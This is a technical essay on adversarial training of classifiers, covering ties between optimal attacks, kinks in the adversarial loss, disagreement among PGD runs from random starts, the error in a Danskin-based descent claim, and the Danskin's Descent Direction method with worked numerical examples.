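- Class B trails by 1.5, and the difference in weights is (−6, 8), a vector of length 10.

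An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.1 can gain 0.5 for A or 1.0 for B, which brings either class within 0.5 of the correct one. The attack towards A is (0.06, 0.08) and the attack towards B is (−0.06, 0.08). The input gradient at the clean image is (3, 4), which points only towards A. If training raises B's score slightly, B becomes the better target, so the slope of the adversarial loss with respect to that score jumps from 0 to 1. A single gradient step from the clean image would still attack A. Cross-entropy blends the scores of the wrong classes instead of taking the highest, but Liu and colleagues point out that the resulting adversarial loss is still not smooth everywhere for linear classifiers with three or more classes.

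Having no preferred direction is therefore only one cause of kinks. In the example with A and B, the attacker has two equally good plans but still clearly prefers one of them locally.

### Opposite attacks that tie

When the input gradient is exactly zero, the curvature of the loss decides which attack is best. Close to the clean image, the loss rises by about

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

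where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. Let λ₁ be its largest eigenvalue, assumed positive, and u the corresponding eigenvector of length 1. Under an L2 budget, the largest rise is ε²λ₁/2, and the attacker reaches it at both εu and −εu, because reversing δ leaves the quadratic form unchanged.

This tie produces a kink in the adversarial loss if the gradient along u passes through zero at a nonzero rate as the parameters change. The loss at one of the two attacks then rises relative to their average while the loss at the other falls, as happens with aδ + δ². If the gradient at the clean image is zero for all parameters, the two attacks stay tied, and in this quadratic approximation they have the same parameter gradient and produce no kink.

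A kink can then still arise if the two largest eigenvalues cross. For two pixels with H = diag(1 + θ, 1 − θ), the adversarial loss is ε²(1 + |θ|)/2. At θ = 0 every direction is equally good, so the attacker has no preferred direction at all. The attacker changes only the first pixel when θ is positive and only the second when θ is negative.

### Attacks on a change in the prediction

Some training methods attack a loss whose input gradient at the clean image is always zero. Instead of the correct label, they use the model's own clean prediction as the reference and measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the class probabilities are p₁, p₂, … for the clean image and q₁, q₂, … for the altered one, the divergence is

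$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The loss is zero when the model's predictions for the clean and perturbed images agree, and positive otherwise. The clean image is therefore a minimum, and the gradient there must be zero if the model is differentiable. Starting from the clean image, an FGSM step would leave every pixel unchanged, and so would any number of PGD steps.

*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) already points out the zero derivative and starts from a random direction. The method, virtual adversarial training (VAT), penalises the largest change in the prediction within an L2 budget. Because it needs no labels for this penalty, it can also train on unlabelled images. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, find the attack as follows:

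1. Draw a random vector d of length 1.
2. Compute the input gradient of the KL divergence at x + ξd, where ξ is 0.000001.
3. Rescale this gradient to length 1 and use it as the new d.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if desired, then attack with εd.

The gradient in step 2 is approximately ξHd. Multiplying by H stretches the part of d that lies along u more than any other part, so repeating the step turns d towards u or −u. This is the power iteration method for finding eigenvectors. Suppose H has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and u is the first coordinate direction. A starting d of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.95, 0.32) after one round, while (−0.6, 0.8) becomes (−0.95, 0.32). The random draw decides which of the two opposite attacks the method finds.

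Miyato and colleagues found that using more than one round brought no substantial improvement. This may be partly because, with K classes, H has at most K − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, since the probabilities must add up to one. A single multiplication by H removes every part of d that has no effect on the prediction to second order. For two classes, it leaves only u or −u. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) applies the same derivation to the classification of radio signals.

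The tie between u and −u is usually only approximate, since the KL divergence isn't exactly quadratic. For example, if a two-class model gives one class a probability of 90% and an attack can shift the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1 in either direction, the quadratic approximation gives a divergence of 0.045 both ways. The true divergence is 0.035 if the model becomes more confident and 0.059 if it becomes less confident. Kim, Choi and Kim (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, therefore compute the divergence for both signs and keep the larger. They also prove that, for a two-class linear model and a small enough budget, the best attack moves the image towards the decision boundary, which agrees with these numbers. At a clean probability of 50%, the two signs tie exactly.

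The attack's sign matters much more for training when the training step holds the clean prediction fixed. If the step can change both the clean and the attacked prediction, the quadratic approximation gives both signs the same parameter gradient, ε²∇λ₁/2, where ∇λ₁ is the gradient of λ₁ with respect to the parameters. Miyato and colleagues give this as the limit after many rounds, but their algorithm, VAT, holds the clean prediction fixed. At a clean probability of 50%, shifting the log-odds by 1 or −1 changes the probability to 73% or 27%. Adding a constant to only the attacked log-odds then changes the divergence with a slope equal to the attacked probability minus the clean one, which is 0.23 for one sign and −0.23 for the other. Adding the constant to both the clean and the attacked log-odds gives slopes of only −0.02 and 0.02. So in VAT the random start can reverse the main part of a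 training step, even though the two attacks are equally strong.

TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, has the same difficulty at the clean image. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to control how much clean accuracy a model gives up for robustness. Its usual multiclass loss is the clean cross-entropy plus β times the largest KL divergence within the budget. *SORA* (2026), a study of fast adversarial training, runs TRADES with ten PGD steps and β = 6 on CIFAR-10. The attack algorithm in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) begins by adding a small amount of Gaussian noise to the image. Even very small noise is enough to start the attack, because a weak gradient doesn't shorten a PGD step. Under an L∞ budget, the best attacks in the quadratic approximation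 are corners of the allowed region rather than eigenvectors, but opposite corners are still equally good.

The zero gradient comes from using the KL divergence, not from taking the clean prediction as the reference. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues write the robustness term as a decreasing function of f(x)f(x′), where f is the model's score and its sign gives the predicted class. Starting from the clean image, an attacker can raise this term by pushing f(x′) towards the opposite sign. The gradient at the clean image is generally nonzero unless f(x) is zero, in which case the model predicts neither class.

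*On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) shows that, for small budgets, the TRADES term penalises the whole Jacobian, the table of how each output responds to each pixel. Ordinary adversarial training penalises only the gradient of the loss for the correct label. The two methods can therefore produce different attacks on the same image.

### Does robust training lead to these points?

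Adversarial training penalises the size of the input gradient by approximately ε‖g‖∗, so it may push models towards zero gradients and therefore towards kinks. For linear classifiers, we can work out when this happens.

Under an L2 budget, the only kink is at θ = 0. The slopes there imply that θ = 0 minimises the average adversarial loss exactly when the average of yx over the training images has length at most ε. L2 training therefore ends at the kink only if the budget is so large that a constant classifier is best, as in the one-parameter example with ε = 1.2.

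Under an L∞ budget it can end at a kink while the model still classifies well. Let mₙ be the worst-case margin of image n, and weight each image by wₙ = 1/(1 + exp(mₙ)), so that badly classified images count most. With the other weights fixed, the best value for the weight of pixel i is zero exactly when

$$\Big|\sum_n w_n\,y_n x_{n,i}\Big|\le \varepsilon\sum_n w_n$$

The left side measures how well the pixel predicts the label. If an attacker can cancel this signal by moving the pixel by ε, training gives the pixel zero weight. The trained model is then at a kink in the loss for every such pixel. All images share these kinks, so more data of the same kind doesn't smooth them out.

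The argument is much weaker for networks. Multiplying a loss by 0.01 makes every input gradient a hundred times smaller but leaves the best attacks and the positions of the kinks unchanged. How clearly the attacker prefers one direction depends on the size of the gradient relative to how much it changes across the budget. If training reduces both by the same factor, the preference is as clear as before. Training might also cause the loss to curve downward around the image, in which case a zero gradient produces no kink.

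*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) offers some indirect evidence. Some of the paper's TRADES training runs on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, ended in gradient masking. In one such run, the model classified 28.7% of images correctly under ten-step PGD but only 12.2% under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. A normal run with the same settings scored 24.4% under PGD and 24.3% under Square Attack.

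Li and colleagues found that this failure became less common as β increased, the opposite of what we would expect if pressure to flatten the loss caused it. With a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs failed at β = 1, seven at β = 3 and none at β = 6. In the failed runs, the loss around the images was also rugged, not flat, so the PGD attack probably faced a gradient that kept changing direction rather than one that had vanished. These results count against the idea that stronger robust training generally leads to points without a preferred direction, but settling the question would require measuring the clean-image gradient and the curvature together, at the same budget, as training proceeds.

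## How attacks from different starts disagree

Comparing only the losses of two attacks would miss the reversed training steps that random starts can cause in virtual adversarial training. Two PGD runs on the same model and image can disagree in four respects:

- the input change δ at which each run ends
- the parameter gradient at that δ, which training would use
- the loss at that δ
- the verdict, meaning whether the model misclassifies the altered image

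If two runs on a deterministic network end at the same δ, they also have the same parameter gradient, loss and verdict. Two runs with the same parameter gradient normally have the same loss and verdict too. Most classifiers add a learned constant, called a bias, to each class's score before converting the scores to probabilities. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the bias of class k is the probability of class k, minus 1 if k is the correct class. For these classifiers, equal parameter gradients therefore mean equal class probabilities, which determine the loss and the verdict.

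None of this works in reverse, as these pairs of attacks show:

| Pair of attacks | Input change | Parameter gradient | Loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They differ only at a pixel that the program crops away before the first layer | differs | same | same | same |
| Corners (0.10, −0.10) and (−0.10, −0.10) of the two-pixel example at c = 0, with two classes | differs | differs | both 2.40 | both wrong |
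| The same corners at c = 2 | differs | differs | 2.60 and 2.20 | both wrong |
| The correct class has probability 0.4 under both; the other 0.6 goes to one class under one attack and to nine classes equally under the other | differs | differs | both 0.92 | one wrong, one right |

Training steps based on the two corners would move c in opposite directions.

### Distant attacks with similar losses

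Mądry and colleagues attacked five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images, using both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each image and continued each run until its loss levelled off. For a given image and network, the final losses were tightly concentrated, with no outliers, but the input changes were far apart. The distances between them were close to the expected distance between two random points in the budget, and the angles between them were close to 90°.

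Two points chosen uniformly at random within an L∞ budget of ε are about ε√(2n/3) apart in L2 distance, where n is the number of pixel values in the image. This distance is about 6.9 for MNIST (n = 784, ε = 0.3) and 1.42 for CIFAR-10 (n = 3,072, ε = 8/255).

Mądry and colleagues also measured the loss along the straight line between pairs of maxima. The loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The two-pixel example at c = 0 shows the same pattern, with a loss of 2.40 at both corners, 1.40 halfway between them, and 1.33 on average over random points. The dip rules out the runs having just stopped at different places on one flat top, although a curved path between the maxima might avoid the dip.

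These results are detailed but cover only ten images. If none of 100,000 independent runs on an image reaches a certain maximum, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 random starts lead to it. This doesn't limit how high that maximum could be, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with much larger losses could exist.

Cevher shows a similar pattern in a pair of plots. The L2 distances between attacks from different starts are not close to zero, while the attacks' losses cluster at a value described in the caption as much larger than the clean loss. The loss axis runs from about 0.56 to 0.64, so the difference from the clean loss is large compared with the spread of the attack losses but small in absolute terms. Similar losses don't prove an exact tie, though a near-tie can matter just as much for a training step.

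Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks*, measured the disagreement on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255. They ran 20-step PGD ten times on each of 100 images, first from ordinary random starts and then from starts chosen by their own method, output diversified initialisation (ODI). ODI picks a random direction in the space of class scores and takes two large steps that push the model's scores that way before the attack begins. The averages over pairs of runs were:

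| | Ordinary random starts | ODI starts |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance between images, before PGD | 1.419 | 2.178 |
| L2 distance between images, after PGD | 1.152 | 1.302 |
| Distance between class scores, before PGD | 0.376 | 6.406 |
| Distance between class scores, after PGD | 0.572 | 1.091 |
| Cosine similarity of input gradients, before PGD | 0.900 | 0.672 |
| Cosine similarity of input gradients, after PGD | 0.939 | 0.881 |

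The cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The ordinary starts were as far apart as the formula predicts, and PGD reduced the distance between them by only about a fifth. Still, these runs had more in common than those of Mądry and colleagues. If every pixel value had ended at an edge of its allowed range, a distance of 1.152 would mean that two runs ended at opposite edges for about 11% of the values, compared with 50% for independent random choices. The angle between the two input changes would then be about 39°, so attacks from different starts probably don't always end up at right angles.

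Runs can also agree because their starting points are too similar. On one CIFAR-10 image, Tashiro and colleagues ran each method from 100 starts and recorded the margin loss, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. A positive value means a misclassification. The ordinary starts all had values around −1, and most of their runs ended below zero. Some runs from ODI starts succeeded on the same image. Similar starts may also explain the concentrated losses that Mądry and colleagues found, since all their runs began at uniformly random points.

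None of these experiments compares parameter gradients directly. The input gradients in the table were nearly parallel, but they are weak evidence of how the loss changes with the model's weights. Because the class scores differed after PGD, the argument about biases implies that the parameter gradients generally differed too, though perhaps not by much. Such differences explain why, as Latorre and colleagues found, a step based on one optimal attack can raise the adversarial loss.

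*MemLoss* (2025) varied the number of PGD steps and restarts on a CIFAR-10 model trained with a form of TRADES, and robust accuracy fell only slightly. Few verdicts changed, but the runs could still have found very different input changes, which robust accuracy does not measure. The paper concludes that the attack was close to its full strength. That conclusion calls for caution, because most ordinary starts failed on one image where ODI succeeded.

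Durgule recorded whole PGD runs on 3,000 correctly classified images per model, with one random start per image. The average loss levelled off before the 20th step. Two adversarially trained models had similar average loss curves but substantially different robust accuracy. The models differed more clearly in the number of steps before the first misclassification.

### Why runs end in different places

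One reason attacks from different starts disagree is that the loss has several peaks. Each peak has a basin, the set of starting points from which an attack climbs to that peak. In the two-pixel example at c = 2, the basins meet at δ₁ = −0.01. With more than two classes, different basins can belong to different wrong classes. In the linear classifier from the previous section, classes A and B tie under an L2 budget of 0.1. An attack from the clean image always moves toward A. But at about 19% of random starts in the disc, B scores higher than A, and small gradient steps from there lead to B. The two final attacks are 0.12 apart and have exactly the same loss.

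Such exact ties between separate peaks are a coincidence at any given set of parameters, unless a symmetry or the training process produces them. Ties along flat directions are more common. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust MNIST network had turned into a few thresholding filters, which ignore any pixel that stays below a certain brightness even after the attack. The input gradient at such a pixel is zero, and so is its sign, so PGD leaves the pixel at its random starting value. Two runs will differ at these pixels no matter how many steps they take, but the difference doesn't affect the loss. This may explain part of the large distances on MNIST, but not the dips in loss between maxima.

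The sign in the PGD update also exaggerates small differences. If a slight change in a pixel's gradient reverses its sign, the pixel can end at the opposite edge of the budget, 2ε away. Suppose two runs on a CIFAR-10 image end at corners that differ in 340 of the 3,072 values, and these values account for 1% of the L1 norm of the input gradient. With ε = 8/255, the L2 distance between the corners is 1.16. In the linear approximation, choosing the wrong edge for all 340 values reduces the attack's gain in loss by only 2%. Two attacks under an L∞ budget can therefore be far apart in L2 distance and still produce nearly the same loss.

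A fixed step size can make runs end at different points even when they are circling the same peak. If the loss for one pixel is −δ² and each step has length 0.04, a run starting at 0.010 alternates between 0.010 and −0.030, while a run starting at 0.015 alternates between 0.015 and −0.025. The random start determines which two points a run alternates between, and only smaller steps bring the runs together.

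Saturation causes a different kind of disagreement. Cross-entropy is nearly flat when the model gives the correct class a probability close to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, if the correct class's score exceeds all the others by more than about 100, the other classes' computed probabilities are exactly zero and the input gradient vanishes. Every pixel then stays at its random starting value, so two runs end far apart, both with a loss of zero.

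As a model grows more confident in a wrong answer, cross-entropy keeps rising, but its derivatives with respect to the class scores level off. If two attack runs end at losses of 5 and 9, the correct class has probabilities of 0.0067 and 0.0001, and the derivatives with respect to that class's bias are −0.993 and −0.9999. The runs differ greatly in loss but give almost the same training gradient for that bias.

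Gradient masking can make runs scatter, because the input gradient keeps changing direction, or make them all stall at a low loss. The second case is more misleading because the runs agree. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes measuring masking by the cosine similarity between the input changes found by FGSM and ten-step PGD, averaged over images. A low value suggests that the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide for the attack.

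But a low cosine similarity can also mean that good attacks lie in several directions. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) compared a single-step attack with a multi-step one on Inception v3, an image classifier. On the ordinary model, the average similarity between the two attacks was 0.13, although the single-step attack came within 19% of the optimum loss on average. Two attacks can therefore point in very different directions and still reach broadly similar losses. The similarity fell to 0.02 after training on single-step attacks, which is consistent with masking. The tied corners in the two-pixel example have a similarity of zero without any masking.

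### Separating an unfinished search from a tie

Runs can also differ simply because they stopped too early. To check for this, continue the runs from the same starts and track both the gap between their losses and the distance between their input changes. The two-pixel example with a step size of 0.04 gives three typical results:

| Starting points | Gap and distance after 1 step | Gap and distance after 5 steps | Explanation |
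|---|---|---|---|
| (0.08, −0.03) and (0.02, 0.09), c = 2 | 1.20 and 0.13 | 0 and 0 | unfinished search for one maximum |
| (0.08, −0.03) and (−0.05, 0.02), c = 2 | 0.77 and 0.20 | 0.40 and 0.20 | two unequal maxima |
| (0.08, −0.03) and (−0.05, 0.02), c = 0 | 0.39 and 0.20 | 0 and 0.20 | tie |

After one step, all three pairs look alike because the two attacks in each pair are at different points with different losses. After five steps, only the tied pair has equal losses at points that are still apart.

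On a real network, the result needs more checks. Repeating the test with a smaller step size shows whether a remaining gap comes from runs that keep stepping past a peak. Measuring the loss along the line between the two attacks helps identify flat directions, because the loss doesn't dip if the difference between the attacks doesn't affect the model. If the input gradient was zero from the start, an apparent tie may only mean that both searches failed. No numerical test can distinguish an exact tie from a gap smaller than its precision, so in practice the test finds near-ties.

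A single run can also be checked for convergence. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proposes a criterion for this, the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC). It is the largest further rise in loss that the input gradient g at the current attack δ predicts within the budget. Under an L∞ budget it equals

$$\mathrm{FOSC}=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-g\cdot\delta$$

After one step from (0.08, −0.03) at c = 2, the attack is at (0.10, −0.07) and the gradient is (22, −4). FOSC is therefore 2.60 − 2.48 = 0.12, which is exactly how much the loss rises in the next step. FOSC is zero at the corner (0.10, −0.10).

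FOSC is also zero at the worse corner, (−0.10, −0.10), and at the point where the attack gets stuck in Liang and colleagues' example. A low value means that a run can gain little more by following its gradient, but the run may still not have found the best attack.

### When the loss and the verdict disagree

Even when two runs have both converged, the one with the higher cross-entropy may be the less successful attack. Cevher gives an example with four classes, where the correct class is "dog":

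| | Dog | Other three classes | Cross-entropy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0.49 | 0.51, 0, 0 | 0.71 | wrong |
| Attack 2 | 0.26 | 0.24, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.35 | correct |

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, but an attack succeeds only if another class has a higher probability. Attack 2 lowers the probability of "dog" further, but spreads the difference so evenly across the other classes that "dog" is still the most probable. A search that maximises cross-entropy would therefore keep Attack 2 and discard the adversarial example it had already found.

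In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue that the usual attack has a fundamental weakness, because even a perfect search for the highest loss may fail to produce a misclassification when one is possible. They write that the loss can be "arbitrarily large" while the model is still correct.

For cross-entropy with a fixed number of classes K, however, the loss on a correct prediction cannot exceed log K, because the correct class must have a probability of at least 1/K. The loss on a wrong prediction must be at least log 2, or 0.69, because some other class has at least as much probability as the correct one. So the prediction could be either correct or wrong only if the loss is between these two values. With two classes the values are equal, and a higher loss never means a less successful attack. With ten classes the range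 is 0.69 to 2.30, and with 1,000 it is 0.69 to 6.91. The losses of Cevher's two attacks lie just inside the ends of the range for four classes, 0.69 to 1.39.

Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker instead maximise the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The difference between two classes' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so Attack 1 has a margin of log(0.51/0.49) = 0.04 and Attack 2 has one of log(0.25/0.26) = −0.04. The margin therefore correctly ranks Attack 1 higher. Robey and colleagues prove that if the largest margin over all wrong classes and all allowed input changes is positive, the attack that reaches it causes a misclassification. If the largest margin is negative, no allowed change causes a misclassification.

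The Best Targeted Attack (BETA) algorithm runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the input change with the largest margin. This takes nine searches for CIFAR-10 and 999 for a data set with 1,000 classes. It also removes one source of disagreement, since the starting point no longer determines which wrong class a run pursues. But the margin for a single class can still have several peaks in a deep network, so BETA's random starts can lead to different answers. The proof applies only to the true maximum, which a search may miss.

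## Whether the gradient at one attack lowers the adversarial loss

Suppose that a search reaches the true maximum and the parameter gradient there is nonzero. A small enough training step against that gradient will lower the loss at that attack. Mądry and colleagues claimed that the step also lowers the adversarial loss. Latorre and colleagues refuted this claim in 2023, describing it as the general understanding of the method.

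### The corollary and the error in its proof

Mądry and colleagues present the claim as a corollary of Danskin's theorem. Let δ̄ be a maximiser at θ, and let g be the parameter gradient there. According to the corollary, if g is not zero, then −g is a descent direction for the adversarial loss φ. The proof has three steps:

1. By Danskin's theorem, the slope of φ in a direction h is the largest value of h · ∇L(θ, δ) over all maximisers δ.
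2. Take h = g. Since δ̄ is one of the maximisers, the slope is at least g · g = ‖g‖², which is positive.
3. Therefore −g is a descent direction.

The first two steps are correct, and they prove that φ rises in the direction g. The third step assumes that a function that rises in one direction must fall in the opposite one. This holds wherever φ has a gradient, but Cevher points out that the directional derivative is one-sided, so at a kink the slopes in the directions g and −g need separate calculations. For −g, the theorem gives

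$$\varphi'(\theta;-g)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)}\big(-g\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta)\big)=-\min_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} g\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta)$$

The attack δ̄ contributes −‖g‖² to this maximum, but another maximiser may contribute a larger value, so the slope along −g is at least −‖g‖². The slope is negative exactly when g makes an angle of less than 90° with the parameter gradient at every maximiser.

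A unique maximiser always meets this condition. Cevher's lecture presents uniqueness as the only case in which −g must be a descent direction, which is slightly too strict. When several attacks tie, −g is still a descent direction if their gradients all point in broadly similar directions.

The argument is valid when the inner problem is a minimisation. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), a study of adversarial inputs and poisoned models, applies Danskin's theorem to the smallest loss over the allowed inputs. The slope of this minimum in direction h is the smallest value of h · ∇L over the tied inputs. Choosing h = −g, where g is the gradient at one of those inputs, makes the slope at most −‖g‖², because lowering any one of the tied losses lowers the minimum. When the inner problem is a maximisation, lowering just one of the tied losses does not lower the maximum, and a training step may also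 raise the others.

Other papers repeated the claim. *TEAM* (2020), which proposes an attack based on Taylor expansions, states in nearly the same words that gradients at inner maximisers give descent directions. In a 2023 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Latorre and colleagues gave a counterexample in which the step raises the adversarial loss at any learning rate. Cevher, one of the co-authors, describes the error as "subtle". In 2026, researchers still cite Danskin's theorem as the basis of PGD training because they believe PGD gets close enough to the best attack. This claim is weaker than the corollary, but it doesn't deal with ties.

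### A rise in the loss away from any minimum

In the |θ| example, the step from θ = 0 fails for an uninteresting reason, because zero is the minimum and no step could lower the loss. Adding a second parameter gives the loss room to fall:

$$f(\theta)=0.5\,\theta_1+\max_{\delta\in[-1,1]}\delta\theta_2=0.5\,\theta_1+|\theta_2|$$

This function has no minimum, since lowering θ₁ always lowers it. At θ = (1, 0), its value is 0.5 and every attack gives the same loss. The parameter gradient at an attack δ is (0.5, δ), so δ = 1 gives g = (0.5, 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, a gradient descent step moves θ to (0.95, −0.1). The loss at δ = 1 falls to 0.375, but the loss at δ = −1 rises to 0.575, so the adversarial loss rises from 0.5 to 0.575.

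The slope of f along −g is 0.75, although the corollary implies that it is negative, so a step with learning rate η raises f by 0.75η however small η is. The step lowers f only if the chosen δ lies strictly between −0.25 and 0.25. PGD doesn't move δ toward this range, because the input gradient is θ₂, which is zero here, so each run stays at its random start. Only a quarter of uniformly drawn starts give a descent direction.

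An exact tie is rare, but a step along −g can also raise f near one. At θ = (1, 0.01), the only maximiser is δ = 1 and −g is a descent direction, but the step lowers f only if the learning rate is below about 0.027. At a learning rate of 0.1, f rises from 0.51 to 0.565. The step at that rate raises f whenever θ₂ is between −0.0375 and 0.0375.

A better step was available from (1, 0). The attacks δ = 1 and δ = −1 have parameter gradients (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). Their average is (0.5, 0), which is the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the tied gradients. Moving against it with a step size of 0.1 leads to (0.95, 0), where f is 0.475.

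### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). For one image, it works as follows:

1. Run the attack M times from different starts, giving input changes δ₁, …, δ_M.
2. Compute the parameter gradient gᵢ at each δᵢ.
3. Find non-negative weights α₁, …, α_M that add up to 1 and make the weighted average of the gradients as short as possible.
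4. Move the parameters a short way against this average, g*.

Step 3 is a small optimisation problem:

$$g^*=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i g_i,\qquad \alpha\in\arg\min_{\alpha_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i\alpha_i=1}\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i g_i\Big\|^2$$

The shortest average, g*, works because moving a little way from it towards any gradient gᵢ gives another weighted average, which can't be shorter. So g* · (gᵢ − g*) can't be negative, which means that g* · gᵢ is at least ‖g*‖². Unless g* is zero, it therefore makes an angle of less than 90° with every gᵢ. If the M attacks also include all the maximisers, −g* is a descent direction, and φ falls along it at a rate of ‖g*‖². If g* is zero, no direction lowers φ at a nonzero rate, and θ may be a minimum.

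A step against the equally weighted average of the gradients doesn't always lower the adversarial loss. If the two tied gradients were (0.5, 3) and (0.5, −1), that average would be (0.5, 1), and a step against it would raise the loss at the second attack. The shortest weighted average has weights 1/4 and 3/4 and is again (0.5, 0).

The guarantee depends on finding all the maximisers, or enough of them that their weighted averages cover the rest. Suppose that in the two-parameter example each run independently ends at 1 or −1 with equal probability. Two runs then end at the same attack half the time, and when they do, DDi takes the same uphill step as ordinary training. With ten runs, the chance of this is 1 in 512.

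Including an attack with a lower loss is less harmful. As long as every true maximiser is among the M attacks, a nonzero g* still gives a descent direction, though often a slower one. But a weak attack can also make g* zero before training reaches the minimum. In the |θ| example at θ = 3, the best attack has a gradient of 1, and the opposite attack, whose loss is much lower, has a gradient of −1. If both are in the set, their shortest average is zero, so training stops at θ = 3 instead of reaching the minimum at 0. DDi therefore needs attacks with nearly equal losses as well as different gradients.

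The extra computation comes mainly from the attacks. A run of K steps needs K input gradients, and training on its result needs one parameter gradient, so DDi with M runs needs M(K + 1) gradient computations per image instead of K + 1. With ten runs of ten steps each, this is 110 instead of 11. DDi also stores M parameter gradients, each as large as the model. For a network with 11 million parameters stored as 32-bit numbers, ten gradients take up 440 megabytes. Finding the weights takes little computation by comparison, because it requires only the M × M table of inner products gᵢ · gⱼ.

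### What DDi achieved in experiments

On a small synthetic problem, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi gave better directions than a PGD attack. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10. For networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, training was more stable with DDi than with PGD, and robust accuracy rose faster early in training. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance over the current batch of images. Most image classifiers use it with ReLUs, and Latorre and colleagues say that ordinary PGD training still performs better for such networks, which current theory can't explain.

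The favourable result therefore comes from the setting that the theory covers. Cevher also plots runs in which the group put back batch normalisation, ReLUs and momentum, which adds part of the previous steps to each new one. Cevher, who co-wrote the refutation, concedes in the lecture that in practice "the lack of descent does not seem to matter".

The gain in stability is also hard to interpret. Because g* is the shortest weighted average of the gradients in the set, it is never longer than any one of them. In the two-parameter example, its length is 0.5, while the gradient at δ = 1 has length 1.12. DDi therefore takes shorter steps at the same learning rate, unless the training program rescales them, and shorter steps could steady training by themselves. Comparing DDi with a plain average of the same gradients, at matched step lengths, would show how much the choice of weights contributes.

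DDi looked much stronger on text at first. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adapted it to classifiers of film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes data set and measured accuracy under four attacks that alter words or characters:

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 17.8% to 31.4% |
| DDi | 87.9% | 39.2% to 66.7% |
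| DDi, with attacks found on a recalibrated copy | 87.9% | 18.4% to 31.8% |

For the last row, the researchers divided the model's class scores by a constant, called the temperature, chosen so that the model's confidence better matched its accuracy on held-out reviews. This doesn't change the predicted class of any text. They searched for attacks on this recalibrated copy, then tested the resulting texts on the original model. Almost all of DDi's apparent advantage vanished. The DDi model had been so confident that its probabilities barely responded to changes in the text, which left the attacks little information to guide their search. The model trained with PGD lost its apparent advantage in the same way, so the problem isn't specific to DDi. A rise in measured accuracy isn't enough to show that a method trains in a better direction.

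### Progress without descent at every step

If single attacks can give uphill steps, why does ordinary adversarial training work as well as it does? One answer is that an optimisation method doesn't have to lower the loss at each step. The two-parameter example shows this when we continue it for a few more steps with a learning rate of 0.1. Suppose that the search returns δ = 1 whenever the attacks tie:

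| Step | θ with one attack | Adversarial loss | θ with DDi | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0) | 0.500 | (1.00, 0) | 0.500 |
| 1 | (0.95, −0.1) | 0.575 | (0.95, 0) | 0.475 |
| 2 | (0.90, 0) | 0.450 | (0.90, 0) | 0.450 |
| 3 | (0.85, −0.1) | 0.525 | (0.85, 0) | 0.425 |
| 4 | (0.80, 0) | 0.400 | (0.80, 0) | 0.400 |

After the first uphill step, the attack δ = −1 becomes the unique maximiser, and the next step reverses the increase in loss. The two methods have made exactly the same progress after every second step, although one needed several attacks per step.

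For losses that are convex in the parameters, this behaviour is general. The gradient g at any one maximiser is then a subgradient of φ, so for any other parameters θ′,

$$g\cdot(\theta-\theta')\ \ge\ \varphi(\theta)-\varphi(\theta')$$

If θ′ has a lower adversarial loss than θ, the right side is positive, so a small step against g brings the parameters closer to θ′, even if it raises the loss on the way. With a learning rate η, the squared distance changes as follows:

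$$\|\theta-\eta g-\theta'\|^2\ \le\ \|\theta-\theta'\|^2-2\eta\big(\varphi(\theta)-\varphi(\theta')\big)+\eta^2\|g\|^2$$

In the example, the point (0, 0) has a loss of zero and is a distance of 1 from (1, 0). The first step raises the loss to 0.575 but reduces this distance to 0.955.

Let θ′ be a minimum, R the starting distance from it and G the greatest length of any gradient along the way. Adding up the inequality over K steps with η = R/(G√K) shows that the best loss reached is within RG/√K of the loss at θ′. With a fixed learning rate, the last term of the inequality can outweigh the progress near the minimum, and the parameters keep jumping around until the learning rate falls.

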